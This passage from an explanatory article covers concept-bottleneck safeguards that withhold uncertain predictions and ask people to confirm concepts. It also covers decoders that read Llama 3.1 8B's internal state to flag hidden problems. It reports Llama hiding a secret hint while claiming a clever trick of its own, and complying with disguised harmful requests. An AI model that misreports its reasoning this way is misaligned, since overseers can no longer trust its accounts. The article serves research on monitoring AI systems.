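The filter is weak even on EuroSAT, where the gain is biggest. Of 1,000 predictions, 500 are wrong. The threshold that keeps 475 of the correct predictions also keeps about 356 of the wrong ones, so the error rate among the predictions kept falls only from 50 to 43 percent.

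Nguyen and colleagues show two errors that the concepts help to explain. In one, CLIP misclassified a ship as a car, and the highest-ranked concepts included both "four wheels" and a truck's "cargo area". They attribute the error to a road in the picture, which is plausible, but they didn't remove the road to see whether the label changed.

### Asking a person about one concept

A warning can also lead to a question that someone can answer quickly. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) adds a layer to a concept bottleneck model. This layer withholds uncertain predictions and asks a person to confirm particular concepts.

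Suppose the describer gives a photograph a probability of 0.95 for a long neck and 0.60 for patches. The predictor, which learned from true yes-or-no values, gives "giraffe" a probability of 0.98 with both concepts present, 0.40 with the neck alone, 0.30 with the patches alone and 0.02 with neither. A model that rounds the concept probabilities treats both concepts as present and outputs "giraffe" with a confidence of 0.98, even though the describer gave patches a probability of only 0.60.

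The safeguard instead averages over every combination of concepts, weighted by how likely the combination is:

P(y | x) = Σ_c f(c) Πₖ P(cₖ | x)

Here c is one combination of concept values and f(c) is the predictor's output for it. For the photograph, this gives 0.57 × 0.98 + 0.38 × 0.40 + 0.03 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.72. If the system requires 90 percent confidence, it withholds the prediction.

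It then chooses a concept to ask about. The value of asking about concept k is

qₖ(1 − qₖ)(f₁ − f₀)²

where qₖ is the concept's probability, and f₁ and f₀ are the system's outputs if the person says it is present or absent. This comes to 0.077 for the patches and 0.015 for the neck, so the system asks about the patches. If the person confirms them, the probability of "giraffe" rises to 0.95 and the system gives its answer. If there are no patches, it falls to 0.38 and the system still withholds.

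Joren and colleagues prove that a system which withholds every prediction below 90 percent confidence will be at least 90 percent accurate on the rest, provided that its probabilities are calibrated. For example, nine in ten of the images to which it gives a 0.9 probability of showing a giraffe must show one. The averaging also assumes that the concepts contain everything the image reveals about the label, and that they are independent of one another given the image. The second assumption is doubtful if, for example, poor light hides the neck and the patches together.

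The table shows percent coverage on four two-way tasks at a required confidence of 90 percent. The ordinary network has no concepts, and the plain concept model ignores uncertainty about them. The last column shows coverage with a confirmation budget of 20 percent.

| Task | Ordinary network | Plain concept model | Safeguard | Safeguard with confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warblers | 100 | 74.0 | 87.3 | 100 |
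| Flycatchers | 82.7 | 44.2 | 36.5 | 100 |
| Melanoma | 0 | 0 | 14.3 | 72.9 |
| Skin cancer | 0 | 0 | 36.6 | 39.0 |

Without a person's help, the safeguard answered fewer cases than the ordinary network on both bird tasks and more on both skin tasks. At a required confidence of 80 percent, the ordinary network also answered more skin cancer cases, 86.6 percent against 36.6 percent. The comparison is fair only if 90 percent confidence corresponds to the same accuracy for each method. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 52 to 150 images, so some of the differences may be due to chance. A larger budget didn't always increase coverage. On flycatchers at 95 percent confidence, coverage fell from 100 to 84.6 percent when the budget rose from 10 to 20 percent.

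It mattered which concepts were confirmed. On flycatchers, at the same strict level and a budget of 20 percent, confirming random concepts raised the safeguard's coverage to 63.5 percent, while confirming the chosen ones raised it to 84.6 percent.

The confirmations came from the dataset, as in Koh and colleagues' tests, so the simulated person was always right and, for birds, revealed part of the answer. *Measuring What Matters* classifies the concepts in the skin dataset as subjective, and real dermatologists might disagree about them.

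An evaluation also has to account for the time people spend checking concepts. *Measuring What Matters* defines the work saved as coverage minus the average share of concepts a person has to check. If checking 15 percent of the concepts raises coverage to 40 percent, the saving is 25 percent. An ordinary network that covers 30 percent without any checking would save more.

Checking a few concepts is most attractive when a label depends on many of them. In that paper's Sudoku task, a board is valid only if all 27 of its rows, columns and blocks are valid. A program that misjudges each of them 1 percent of the time, independently, will reject 24 percent of valid boards (1 − 0.99²⁷). Checking the two most doubtful parts takes a person far less work than checking the whole board.

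To get a better signal of doubt, the later paper *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains several concept models and withholds a prediction when they disagree about it. In its example of recognising beavers, a person had to answer fewer questions and the remaining predictions were more accurate.

### Putting a language model's internal state into a list of concepts

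A language model can go wrong in ways that its own account doesn't mention, so a warning may have to come from its internal state. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, place a bottleneck between that state and a second model that answers questions about it. They studied Llama 3.1 8B:

1. Llama processes a text, and an encoder takes its internal state at each token.
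2. The encoder keeps the 16 most active of 32,768 concepts for each token and discards the rest.
3. A decoder, which is an adapted copy of Llama, receives those concepts and a question such as "Is the assistant using any shortcuts to get the answer?", and writes a reply.

The encoder never receives the question, so it can't simply pass on an answer. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post presenting the work, explains that the bottleneck ties the answers to Llama's internal state and gives people something to inspect.

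Training needed no labelled concepts. The team cut web passages into three parts of 16 tokens each and trained the encoder and decoder together to predict the third part from the concepts for the second. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about its user, such as the user's employment.

The concepts are less readable than concepts named in advance. A separate program describes each one afterwards from the texts that activate it most, and the decoder doesn't use those descriptions. The list can also be long. With 16 concepts per token, a 20-token message can have 320 entries. Choosing those 16 from 32,768 can carry about 196 bits per token, even before counting how active each concept is, which leaves plenty of room for leakage.

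Huang and colleagues ran four main tests:

- User attributes. On questions about gender and age, which they had left out of training, the decoder did about as well as LatentQA, a similar decoder that receives the whole internal state.
- Disguised harmful requests. Llama had complied with these, and the question was whether the decoder's reply would recognise the harm. On one kind of disguise it did so half the time, against less than 30 percent for every other method. On another, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the rate.
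- Secret hints. Llama received the answer to a question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked, it tended to claim a clever trick of its own. The decoder was better at revealing the hint, but best of all with the bottleneck removed.
- Injected concepts. The team added the internal pattern for a concept such as "oceans" to Llama's state. The decoder named the concept far more often than LatentQA or Llama itself did.

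LatentQA is a fairer baseline than Llama's own account, which is a weak one. Decoders trained with a bottleneck generally beat LatentQA, sometimes even after the team removed the bottleneck, so it seems to have helped during training. On some tasks, the bottleneck still lost information when the decoder was in use.

The tests of hints and disguised requests used only cases where the hint was present or the disguise had worked, so a decoder that always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly on hints. The results therefore don't give a false-alarm rate, which is needed to calculate how well rejection would work.

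The concept list can also help someone check a surprising reply from the decoder. Llama usually cites the user's safety when it refuses a harmful request, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 refusals, one of the most active concepts had a description beginning "tokens like '.' and mentions of legal or formal contexts". Because full stops are so common, this is weak support for the decoder's reply unless the same concept is much less active for harmless requests.

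Another case is more convincing because an intervention supports the decoder's explanation. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9. For such questions, the decoder's output mentioned times and dates about 30 percent of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active over 90 percent of the time. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing Llama's date-related neurons corrected the error.

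Such an intervention has to be made on Llama, because Llama's answers don't pass through the bottleneck. Changing the concept list would alter the decoder's reply but not Llama's behaviour.

### When the warnings fail

Confidence learned on one kind of input may mean little on another. The guarantee for conceptual safeguards depends on calibration, which can't be assumed for photographs unlike those used to check it. *Measuring What Matters* generates Sudoku boards with empty cells or letters in place of digits, which makes it possible to test confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Predictive Concept Decoders are also sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. A decoder trained on 16 concepts per token sometimes did worse when given 64, although the longer list contained more information.

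Missing concepts can be fairly harmless if the predictor is calibrated. When the listed concepts can't separate two kinds of giraffe, the predictor gives each a probability of about 0.5 and the system withholds the prediction. Rare exceptions are more dangerous. Suppose 98 percent of the tall, patched animals in the training data are giraffes and the rest are statues of giraffes. Without a concept for being alive, the system labels every statue "giraffe" with 98 percent confidence. That confidence matches its average accuracy, even though it is wrong about every statue. Joren and colleagues warn that withholding predictions can widen differences in accuracy or coverage between groups of people, and that the cause may be hard to find in a concept model.

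Most of these methods fail when the describer is confidently wrong. If it gives the absent patches in the earlier example a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.60, the safeguard computes 0.94 for "giraffe" and answers without consulting a person. ORCA has the same weakness because it detects problems when concepts from several classes mix. A cow that scores highly on every giraffe concept is therefore classified as a giraffe with full confidence.

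Asking the describer for its confidence may not help. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four models that describe another model's internal state in words, without using a concept list. Each had to name a secret word that the other model had been trained to hide. One stated 100 percent confidence in both a right and a wrong answer about the same word, and its average stated confidence was higher when it was wrong.

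Agreement over repeated answers worked better. When Torrielli and colleagues sampled twenty answers, the right one had 75 percent agreement and the wrong one 10 percent. When they could list the possible words in advance, scoring each word directly worked best. But agreement can't reveal a mistake that the describer makes every time, because the repeated answers will all match.

A describer may also consistently omit a concept. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies these blind spots and distinguishes what is present in a model's internal state from what the describer can put into words. If a describer has such a blind spot, the problem could be present in the model's internal state without a warning.
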